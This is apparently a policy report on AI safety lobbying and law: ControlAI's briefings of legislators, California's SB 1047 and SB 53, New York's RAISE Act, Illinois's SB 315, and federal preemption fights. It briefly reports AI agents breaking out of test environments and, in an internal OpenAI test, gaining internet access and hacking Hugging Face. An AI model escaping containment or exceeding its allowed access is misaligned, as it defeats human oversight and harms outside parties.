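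| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 to August 2028 |

The AI safety groups' provisions therefore fared better than many that digital rights groups had worked for. Whether the safety provisions change what companies do depends on enforcement. The CeSIA essay argues that even companies that clearly break the Act could plausibly face no meaningful penalties, and cites weak enforcement of the EU's earlier law on social media.

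### Who gets the meetings

Companies have far more access than civil society groups to the people who propose and enforce laws. In 2023 senior European Commission officials held 97 meetings on AI, according to figures from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory cited in the CeSIA essay. Industry had 84 of those meetings, including ten with Google, while civil society had 12 and academics had one.

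British disclosures show a similar imbalance. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, by lgonza and a co-author, counts 530 meetings that ministers held with AI companies and others who favored the technology between late 2024 and the end of 2025. At the science and technology department, which led on AI, meetings with industry outnumbered those with non-industry groups by 8.7 to 1. Google and its DeepMind laboratory had 37 meetings there, more than the 28 for all non-industry groups combined. ControlAI had none there, though it met about one minister elsewhere.

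Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI, and ControlAI staff commented on their draft. But the data on meetings come from public records. Ministers have good reasons to meet companies, which know their own products and employ people, so the totals don't prove undue influence. The totals also leave out informal contact and most of the work of companies' in-house lobbyists.

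Advocates are also few. The CeSIA essay estimates that AI governance in the United States has 3.6 researchers for every advocate. The author would like at least as many advocates as researchers, but says readers should give that view less weight because CeSIA does advocacy.

### How ControlAI recruits legislators

Since late 2024, ControlAI has been writing to ordinary legislators, most of whom have no special interest in AI, and telling them at the first meeting that superintelligence could cause human extinction. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez describes how she did this as one of its policy advisers in Britain.

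She first looked for parliamentarians who already followed AI, but that was slow. Unsolicited emails worked better than she expected. When nobody answered, she wrote again, sometimes many times, and after each meeting she tried to ask for an introduction to a colleague. Two staff members usually led her briefings, which lasted about 45 minutes.

She usually began by showing listeners the 2023 extinction statement and letting them read the list of signatories, since they would ask why they should believe a campaigner's own warning. When some suspected the AI executives on the list of hyping their products, she answered that independent scientists had signed too, and that some employees had risked millions of dollars in shares to speak out.

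García Martínez then used YouGov polling, press articles and comparisons with bridges and medicines, which companies must show to be safe before the public uses them. García Martínez also prepared simple lines for politicians to repeat, such as "AI is grown, not built".

Then she asked the legislator to sign a statement. The British text cites the expert warnings about extinction, describes superintelligence as a threat to national and global security, and calls for the binding regulation the government had promised, but not for a ban. ControlAI puts supporters' names and photographs on its website.

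About one in three of the first 70 or so parliamentarians signed. lgonza and a co-author put the rate at 48.5% by May 2026, excluding people who supported the campaign before meeting ControlAI or signed without a meeting. The two rates may not be comparable, and neither describes legislators in general, because people who accept a briefing are probably more open to its message than those who ignore the email.

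### What the signatures have led to

In Britain, 125 legislators had signed by May 5, 2026, after more than 160 meetings. Ninety-three of the signatories sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. Those in the Commons made up about 7% of MPs. In late July, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) still gave the total as more than 125.

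The speed is impressive for about three full-time advisers who began with no contacts in Parliament. Torchbearer compares it with Zero Hour, a climate campaign that recruited 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, about half ControlAI's pace. It also compares ControlAI with Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign of 2005, which got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, a smaller commitment than ControlAI's statement. But Parliament passed the Climate Change Act three and a half years after the Big Ask began, and ControlAI has not yet achieved anything comparable.

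ControlAI's lobbying has put superintelligence on the parliamentary agenda, and the Lords have debated it twice. In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill with the group's help. It would let ministers order the shutdown of data centers or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 other MPs from three parties sponsored it. Seven months later the government put forward its own clause on AI companies for the same bill. ControlAI may have contributed to this, but several AI agents had broken out of test environments in the meantime, which gave ministers another reason to act.

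In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would ban systems able to seriously damage national security by circumventing or disabling human authorities. Breaking the ban would be a crime, and the government would have to seek a worldwide agreement. The definition depends on what a system can do, so someone would have to judge its capabilities before it was finished. To deal with this, the bill provides for monitoring and restricting work that leads toward superintelligence.

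Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to back this one, but the government replied that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). Fewer parliamentarians backed the ban than the milder statement, which 93 had signed by May.

Another signatory, the Welsh MP Ben Lake, was chosen to open the first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI (Davies, 2026).

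Canadian legislators have gone further in one respect, by signing up to a ban on superintelligence. ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada asks the government to negotiate an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit it. More than 30 legislators support the Canadian campaign, according to ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI*. One of them, Martin Champoux, signed on behalf of the MPs of the Bloc Québécois, which won 22 seats in the 2025 election. If ControlAI counts each of those MPs, his signature could account for most of the total.

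Samuel Buteau, an AI researcher, leads ControlAI's work in Canada, where the group briefed more than 120 MPs and senators in just over nine months. Buteau briefed 34 legislators in February 2026 alone. ControlAI has also testified to two Senate and two House committees. Miotti (2026) says in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that the group's work led to the hearings on superintelligence. Other witnesses included FLI's Max Tegmark and MIRI's Malo Bourgon.

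The hearings also included views other than ControlAI's. When its US director, Connor Leahy, appeared before the Canadian Senate's transport and communications committee on April 15, 2026, senators also heard from Emily Laidlaw, a specialist in cybersecurity law, who told them that Canada needed to update its laws for AI (Senate of Canada, 2026). Hearings put a warning on the public record and let legislators question it, but they don't oblige anyone to act.

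The US campaign is at an earlier stage. ControlAI says it has briefed more than 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025. Most of those meetings were with staff. The Torchbearer paper lists 18 members in about nine months, along with staff from more than 90 offices. A ControlAI job advertisement describes a typical day as emailing dozens of staffers, helping at a lunchtime briefing, meeting congressional offices and revising the materials in the evening. The job focuses on Republicans and national security specialists.

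### Has the 2023 approach stopped working?

Leicht doubts that advocates can still succeed by explaining AI to officials. He wrote after the Paris summit of February 2025, where Vice President JD Vance had dismissed the focus on safety. He argues that in 2023 politicians knew they didn't understand AI and welcomed anyone who could explain it. Advocates explained it and attached their own warnings and policies to the explanation.

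In his view, politicians now know more about AI, and overestimate how much they know, so they no longer want a general introduction. They also see the experts as partisans, and an aide can quickly find out which side someone took on California's vetoed SB 1047. Advising on AI has become ordinary lobbying, so advocates need something that politicians value.

Leicht thinks AI safety advocates lack it. Voters agree with them but seldom put the issue first, and neither US party has made AI safety part of its platform. Quiet deals between the parties remain possible, but mostly for measures that require little political sacrifice, and slowing AI development would require a lot. He warns that calling the same program "AI security" will fool nobody. He also advises against pursuing easy victories, such as some state laws, if those victories tie the movement to unpopular regulation.

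ControlAI's experience counts against the first part of Leicht's argument. Between late 2024 and May 2025, around the time Leicht was writing, García Martínez found that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she briefed were only somewhat familiar with AI, and many were glad to ask "silly questions". The CeSIA essay likewise estimates that at least a third of the policymakers its author has met in international forums don't know that serious people see a major problem.

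But Leicht was mainly concerned with senior decision-makers in the leading AI countries, who are a different audience from a British backbencher who gives a campaigner 45 minutes. There is good evidence in those countries for his point about partisanship. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* found that views in Congress now largely follow party lines, with Democrats wanting more guardrails and Republicans mostly preferring a hands-off approach.

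Legislators from both parties talk about the dangers. At a House hearing in June 2025, the Democrat Jill Tokuda asked about governments losing control of superintelligence. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, said that anyone who felt no urgency was not paying attention, according to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*. At a House roundtable in April 2026, the conversation soon turned to whether AI could dwarf every other challenge facing the country, according to *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI*, from Rep. Min's office.

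By mid-2026, 40 members of Congress (about 7%) had publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people. Only a handful had done so in early 2023. The CeSIA essay that reports this count also says the number has been doubling roughly every 5.5 months. That pace can only describe a recent period, because growth from a handful to 40 in more than three years means doubling about once a year.

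Talking about a danger also takes little commitment. *What Washington says about AGI*, which used an AI model to score members' statements, found only about 20 who took AGI seriously, and most of those with the strongest concerns were Democrats. The CeSIA essay counts roughly three members who push for safety even to their own disadvantage.

The British case most clearly supports the second part of Leicht's argument. ControlAI has shown that legislators will still listen and sign, but Reynolds rejected a law because he feared losing access to American models, and more signatures from backbenchers don't remove that fear. By Leicht's reasoning, passing the law would be bad for the government, and its supporters can't yet make refusing it worse.

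Events have also drawn the attention of politicians whom briefings missed. In September 2026 a researcher named Coxon announced that he was leaving the AI industry and made allegations that spread widely online. Rozen reported that Democrats then led calls for new rules, joined by a smaller number of Republicans. The CeSIA essay concedes that Mythos may have done more for political awareness of cyber risk than all civil society groups combined. But the ministers' advisers its author met were usually interested only in cyberattacks, and some asked whether Mythos was just hype.

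## State laws on frontier AI in California and New York

Congress has passed no general law on AI, so American campaigners have sought state laws instead. California was the obvious place to start because 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies are based there, according to Governor Gavin Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024).

### How a group gets a bill passed

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is called its author, and the outside groups that help draft it and campaign for it are called its sponsors. AI safety groups needed an author for their legislation and found one in Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. His 2024 bill, SB 1047, had three sponsors: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which works on economic policy.

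Committees in each house hold hearings on a bill and can rewrite it. In 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed strengthening SB 1047 by adding outside audits. Interested groups send letters before a hearing, and the committee's staff list them in a public analysis.

Sponsors work hard to lengthen that list. When Wiener tried again in 2025 with SB 53, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed 56 supporters, including the state labor federation, Mothers Against Media Addiction, the University of California and Anthropic. Encode appeared under three names. Nine business groups opposed the bill or wanted changes. Legislators can see from the list whom a vote might please or annoy, though a letter takes very little effort to send.

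If both houses pass a bill, the governor signs or vetoes it. New York's governor can also sign a bill on the understanding that legislators will amend it in their next session.

### SB 1047 and the veto

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Outside auditors would check compliance every year from 2026.

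That text was already a compromise. On August 15, 2024, Wiener accepted a set of amendments that Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, listed for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, where he then worked:

- The bill no longer created a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.
- Company officers no longer risked perjury charges over their safety certificates.
- The state could seek civil penalties only after a violation had caused harm or an imminent threat.
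- Developers had to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence cases, in place of giving "reasonable assurance".
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million adapting an existing model had no duties under the bill.

The last change was for open-source developers, who publish models for others to modify. Much of the rest came from Anthropic, according to *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024). Wiener said he had addressed the industry's core concerns. In a gain for Wiener, developers would now have to publish redacted versions of their safety plans and audit reports.

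The Senate passed an earlier version 32 to 1 in May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1047*. The Assembly passed the amended bill 48 to 16 on August 28, Tech Policy Press reported.

Supporters argued that companies' safety promises were voluntary and unenforceable. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio backed the bill. Hinton wanted a law "with real teeth" and thought California was the natural place to start, according to *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office.

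OpenAI and many others in Silicon Valley opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Critics worried about penalties before any harm had occurred, the cost of another state agency, and developers' liability for what other people did with their models. The August amendments addressed much of this criticism, but they could not satisfy people who thought the danger was imaginary or the state was the wrong regulator. Eight California members of Congress wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind the bill were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site.

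Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe and said that a California-only law might well be justified, but he objected to the bill's design. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security by covering only the largest models, since smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a risky setting and that it was not based on evidence about how AI was developing.

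Newsom's objection about size is hard to reconcile with his signing of SB 53 a year later. That law uses the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations and reserves its main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so small developers of dangerous models escape it more easily than they would have escaped SB 1047. Newsom probably cared more about how demanding the duties were, and about the companies' opposition to them, than about the threshold.

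Wiener complained that the governor's office had not raised its criticisms while there was still time to change the bill. Overriding the veto would have taken two-thirds of each house, and the bill's 48 votes in the Assembly were six short of that.

### The expert report and SB 53

After the veto, Newsom commissioned a report from a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out in June 2025 and proposed a "trust but verify" approach. The group reasoned that companies know most about their own models, so the state should make them disclose what they know and have outsiders check it. As a warning, it cited the tobacco industry, which hid its knowledge that smoking causes cancer. It recommended published safety information, incident reporting,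 independent evaluation and whistleblower protection.

Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around these recommendations. A large developer must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model, but the law sets no standard for how safe the model must be.

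Lawmakers narrowed the bill again late in the session, after lobbying that Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, described. The September 5 amendments reached print less than a week before the Assembly committee's hearing, and its staff warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. The committee's analysis shows how much had gone since July:

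- Independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- A maximum penalty of $10 million, now $1 million.
- Whistleblower protection for contractors, including people hired to test or audit models.
- The attorney general's power to update which developers the law covers.
- Some kinds of reportable incident, unless they had actually caused harm.

The revenue threshold for the heaviest duties also rose from $100 million to $500 million.

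The cuts removed much of the verification that "trust but verify" called for. Anthropic supported the result and contrasted it with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Business groups still objected to the focus on large companies. They correctly pointed out that the governor's own experts had advised in their report against thresholds based on a developer's size, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small developer with an influential model.

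Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, a year to the day after the veto. He presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. But Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) quotes him as saying that the law "does a little, not enough".

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature had passed a tougher bill that summer, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. Assemblymember Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. Their version set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and gave companies 72 hours to report an incident.

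Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on the bill. MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, had predicted that Newsom's signature on SB 53 would give her political cover to sign. SB 53 also gave her a milder text to ask for. She signed on December 19, after agreeing on changes with legislators. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Industry pressure also played a part, according to Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*.

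Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. They replaced much of the bill with California's wording, adopted California's revenue threshold, and cut the fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul had reportedly wanted a flat $1 million fine, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025).

Bores and Gounardes kept the 72-hour deadline. They also secured broad power for New York's Department of Financial Services to write rules, which no regulator in California has. Large developers will pay for the oversight through a levy, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

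| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) | RAISE Act (as amended 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; main duties only if revenue exceeds $500 million | Same thresholds as SB 53, for models developed or operated in New York |
| Duties before release | Safety plan and shutdown ability before training; tests before release; no release if risk is unreasonable | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish summaries of risk assessments | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a transparency report |
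| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | None | None |
| Incident reporting | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Within 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who work on critical risks | Only employees responsible for safety risks | None in the act |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek damages, including punitive damages, as well as penalties | Penalties for breaking disclosure rules or the company's own framework | Penalties for violations |
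| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's training compute cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

For a model that cost $1 billion in computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first penalty of $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53. But the state could have collected that penalty only after harm or an imminent threat, whereas under SB 53 it can fine a company for failing to publish a required document.

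### Encode's part

Encode sponsored both California bills and campaigned for the RAISE Act. Sneha Revanur founded it at 15 as a network of student volunteers. She said in a May 2026 interview that the volunteers' energy had seldom turned into results, so Encode began bringing together groups that already had something at stake, such as bereaved mothers, actors and AI safety researchers.

In her view, SB 1047 had to fail for SB 53 to succeed. Legislators learned about frontier AI from the first campaign, which also built a working relationship with Wiener's office and caught Newsom's attention. Newsom's working group then supplied the core of the second bill. The public record confirms that sequence, since the Assembly committee's staff described SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the working group's recommendations. But the record can't confirm that the failure was necessary, and nobody would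 have needed SB 53 if Newsom had signed SB 1047.

Revanur also credits advocates with extending SB 53 to unreleased models that companies use internally. The law requires large developers to regularly send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risks from internal use. This could matter a great deal, since the most capable models are often not public. But the late amendments kept these summaries confidential, so outside researchers cannot check them.

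OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, told Politico, in an interview that Encode republished, that the company had shaped both the California and New York laws through the governors' offices. He called the strategy "reverse federalism," in which state laws become a national standard if enough big states copy one another. Nathan Calvin, now Encode's general counsel, agreed that OpenAI had influenced the laws, but said it had done so by watering them down. A spokesperson for Newsom denied that any single party had engineered his decisions.

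These accounts are more compatible than they seem. Encode and its allies put frontier AI on the agenda and supplied the bills, while the companies had the most influence at the end, when the governors' objections decided what survived. Lehane also said that Democratic states like these were always going to regulate and the only question was how. If he is right, they would have passed some other AI law without the campaign. But he said this after two years of campaigning by Encode and others, which may partly explain why regulation looked inevitable.

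Encode's relationship with OpenAI has been rough. In 2025 a sheriff's deputy went to Calvin's home and served him with a subpoena from OpenAI. Politico linked the subpoena to his work on SB 53, while Revanur linked it to a court brief in which Encode opposed OpenAI's restructuring. She kept her public criticism of the company measured because she expected to meet its lobbyists in every state.

### Illinois goes further

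Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026. The state House had passed it unanimously, according to Varona's *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate* (2026). The law is modeled on those of California and New York, and adds the yearly independent audits that both states had dropped. It also stops cities and counties from making their own AI rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations.

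OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the bill. Calvin had expected OpenAI to demand an Illinois law without audits, and told Politico that its support was a pleasant surprise.

Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the US AI market, as Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois. Legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. But there were still only three enacted laws in October, when AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compared them.

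### SB 53's first year

Only California's law is in force so far. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the New York and Illinois laws will follow on January 1, 2027. Illinois will not require audits until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

Little is known about what companies have reported to California. Incident reports are exempt from public records requests, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to send the legislature its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027.

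SB 53's first big test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents in an internal OpenAI test gained access to the internet and hacked another company, Hugging Face. At a hearing on August 10, a state emergency official, Jonathan Snow, said the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the law. Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or damage on a catastrophic scale. A model deceiving its developer can count without any injury, but only if the deception substantially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The public learned of the hack from OpenAI and from researchers the company had allowed to investigate part of it.

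Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident, and he has a reasonable case based on the bill's text. A reportable incident could be a model acting on its own without a user's request, or a critical failure of the controls on it, even if no one was hurt. But the event also had to demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, and OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed that it did.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. In September a watchdog group, the Midas Project, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). Because SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, breaking such a promise could violate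 the law.

Attorney General Rob Bonta has announced an investigation into the Hugging Face hack. Even a proven violation of SB 53 would bring a small fine, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold above which the law's main duties apply.

Americans for Responsible Innovation had warned in 2025 that California had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The late amendments made whistleblowers less likely to fill that gap. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that critics say the amendments left too few people eligible for protection. An engineer who discovers a danger but has no responsibility for safety is not a "covered employee".

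OpenAI had opposed SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). After the hack, it asked California to amend the law to "expand safeguards", a phrase quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

### A defeat or a sound bargain?

The veto of SB 1047 was a defeat because the bill would have let California forbid the release of a dangerous model and sue over the damage, powers that none of the three state laws grants. The veto also delayed state AI policy, by about two years according to a former OpenAI employee who spoke to Mission Local. That estimate roughly matches the gap between aud
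it dates, since audits would have begun in California in January 2026 under SB 1047 and will begin in Illinois in January 2028.

Accepting a narrower bill in 2025 is easier to defend, because Wiener and his sponsors were choosing between a bill Newsom would sign and a second veto. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* presents disclosure as a way to gather the information that later rules will need. Revanur also plays down SB 53's direct effect, since many companies already published safety plans voluntarily. She values the law because it gives a large state the staff and experience to act quickly if Congress doesn't.

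Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, likewise call the law a critical first step, and say that California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report is not wholly independent, because Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's working group, is one of its writers and has since joined Anthropic.

Illinois is the best evidence for the bargain. Nine months after Newsom signed a law without audits, Illinois copied it and restored the audit requirement. Many legislators find it safer to extend a big state's existing law than to write the first one. But a shared template can also limit what other states pass. In New York, Hochul used California's text to weaken a bill that had already passed the legislature.

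The concessions of September 2025 look worse. It is unknown whether Newsom would have vetoed the July version, which had larger fines and required audits far in the future. The Illinois legislature had passed an audit requirement by the following May, but by then Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed politicians and OpenAI had changed its position. Narrowing the definition of an incident did the most damage. The law was meant to gather evidence, but under the narrower definition it did not require a report on the most important incident of its first year. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law by January 1, 2027, but only on which models and developers it covers, so changing the definition of an incident will take another bill.

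## The fight over federal preemption of state AI laws

Most of the binding rules that campaigners have won in the United States are state laws, so federal preemption threatens nearly all of them at once. A single clause in an act of Congress could void California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, and a broad one could also void state laws on chatbots and deepfakes.

How much power states would lose depends on the kind of federal law. A floor sets minimum rules and lets states go further. A ceiling stops states from adding to the federal rules. A moratorium stops states from acting even where no federal rules exist. Congress can choose any of these because valid federal law overrides state law under the Constitution. A president cannot impose one alone.

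### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's budget bill, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, with a clause that would have barred states from enforcing most AI rules for ten years. It set no federal rules in their place, which Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* called unprecedented. Goodwin's *Federal AI Moratorium Dies on the Vine* (2025) counted more than 1,000 state bills that the clause would have stopped. Most bills never pass, and many of these had little to do with AI companies. A narrower count by the Future of Privacy Forum, cited in DC Journal's *AI Regulatory Governance in 2026*, found 210 bills in 42 states that could affect private AI development or use.

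Supporters chose the budget bill because it needed only a simple majority in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But the Senate's Byrd Rule bars provisions that don't mainly concern the budget. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, got around this by tying the moratorium to federal grants for AI and broadband.

That choice backfired, according to Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025). Advocacy groups warned that states that regulated AI could lose their share of a $42 billion broadband program as well as the $500 million in new money, which even a governor with no opinion on AI could object to.

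The moratorium's opponents had little else in common. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* lists among them legislators from all 50 states, 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors, who wanted to keep their own powers. Parents' groups, civil liberties organizations and independent musicians called the moratorium a gift to Big Tech, according to *Senator Cruz Joins the States on AI Safe Harbor Collapse*, a post on the artists' rights blog The Trichordist. The president of the Teamsters union called it "a disaster for communities and working people", Dallas Express reported. On Steve Bannon's show, the conservative activist Mike Davis urged viewers to call their senators and stop an "AI amnesty" for monopolists. Davis also texted Trump, advising him to stay neutral, according to Cheddar's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban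 on state AI laws*.

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had the most influence at the end. She feared the moratorium would block state laws that protect children and musicians. On June 29, she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt some of those laws, unless they placed too great a burden on AI. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned that this test could cause a flood of lawsuits, according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Other groups argued that Tennessee could still lose its protections.

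Blackburn withdrew from the deal on Monday night. At about 4:30 a.m. on Tuesday, July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 for an amendment to remove the moratorium. EPIC's *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) credits the amendment to Blackburn, Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins.

### Who deserves credit for the vote

The margin makes senators' opposition to the clause look stronger than it was. Even Cruz voted to remove his own clause once he knew he had lost. Thom Tillis cast the only vote against removal, and he was opposing every amendment on principle. Republicans held 53 seats, so if all the Democrats were opposed, four Republican defectors were enough to remove the clause. The campaign therefore depended on persuading a few senators, and Blackburn mattered most because other Republicans trusted her on technology.

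Several groups claim to have won Blackburn over. Davis told The Washington Post that his Article III Project and Bannon's War Room "sprang into action" after the compromise. The Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Statement on Resounding Rebuke of AI Regulation Moratorium in the Senate* cites calls to senators by the federation's members. These groups had an interest in claiming the win, and Blackburn had her own reason to change her mind, since her state might have lost its laws under the deal.

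AI safety groups also opposed the moratorium. The Alliance for Secure AI, for example, started a six-figure advertising campaign that June, with different messages for different political audiences. But the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes often about catastrophic risk, concluded in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* that the decisive opposition had "essentially nothing to do with the things I worry most about". His conclusion is somewhat more credible because he would have liked to report the opposite.

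The moratorium would probably have failed even without the safety groups, which could not have defeated it alone. They still gained a great deal from its defeat, because Newsom signed SB 53 three months later.

### The defense bill

On November 17, 2025, news broke that House Republican leaders were considering preemption again, this time in the National Defense Authorization Act. Congress passes the bill every year, so legislators often attach measures to it that would struggle to pass on their own. Trump publicly backed the idea the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*).

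Unlike the budget bill, the defense bill needed 60 votes in the Senate. Blackburn and Josh Hawley were opposed, and Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, judged that preemption alone would fall short. In early December, Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up on adding preemption to the defense bill, which he said "wasn't the best place" for it.

Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* credits the defeat to a coalition of child-safety groups, Bannon's wing of the right, AI safety advocates and leftists such as Senator Bernie Sanders. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) credited parents, faith leaders, unions and state lawmakers, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Safety groups may have mattered more this time than in July, since ARI was now speaking publicly for the coalition,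 but the 60-vote requirement would have made the measure hard to pass anyway.

Transformer also argued that the industry had used up Trump's goodwill and gained nothing, and that preemption without meaningful federal rules no longer had a chance of passing Congress. Nathan Leamer, an industry campaigner, had already endorsed a federal framework that his side would have found too broad six months earlier.

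### Executive Order 14365

Trump then tried to do what he could without Congress. On December 11, 2025, he signed Executive Order 14365, which gave federal agencies several tools:

- The Justice Department had to create a task force to sue states, partly on the ground that their AI laws interfere with interstate commerce.
- The Commerce Department had to identify "onerous" state AI laws and make states that had them ineligible for some broadband money.
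- The Federal Trade Commission and the Federal Communications Commission had to consider whether federal rules could override state ones.
- White House advisers had to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare certain state laws, including those on child safety.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that the next president could quickly revoke such an order, and that the order would change little unless courts ruled against the states. Cato also thought the broadband condition looked much like the one that had failed in Congress.

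A year later, all three state laws on frontier AI have survived. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Pritzker signed Illinois's stricter law the following July. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants may have discouraged legislators elsewhere, but such an effect would be hard to detect.

In July 2026, a proposal from the administration singled out Colorado's law against "algorithmic discrimination", which the state had already repealed, according to Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. Federal pressure may have contributed to the repeal, but Colorado had postponed the law in August 2025, before the order existed, because businesses and its own governor objected.

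Companies have brought their own lawsuits, so far without much success. Elon Musk's xAI asked a federal court to block Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images, which carries penalties of $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the judge refused in September 2026, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. xAI has appealed. The ruling is weak evidence of whether the government's interstate commerce argument would succeed, because the case is about free speech and the judge's reasons were largely about delay. Another court refused to block a California law that makes companies disclose what is in their training data, and that case is on appeal, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*.

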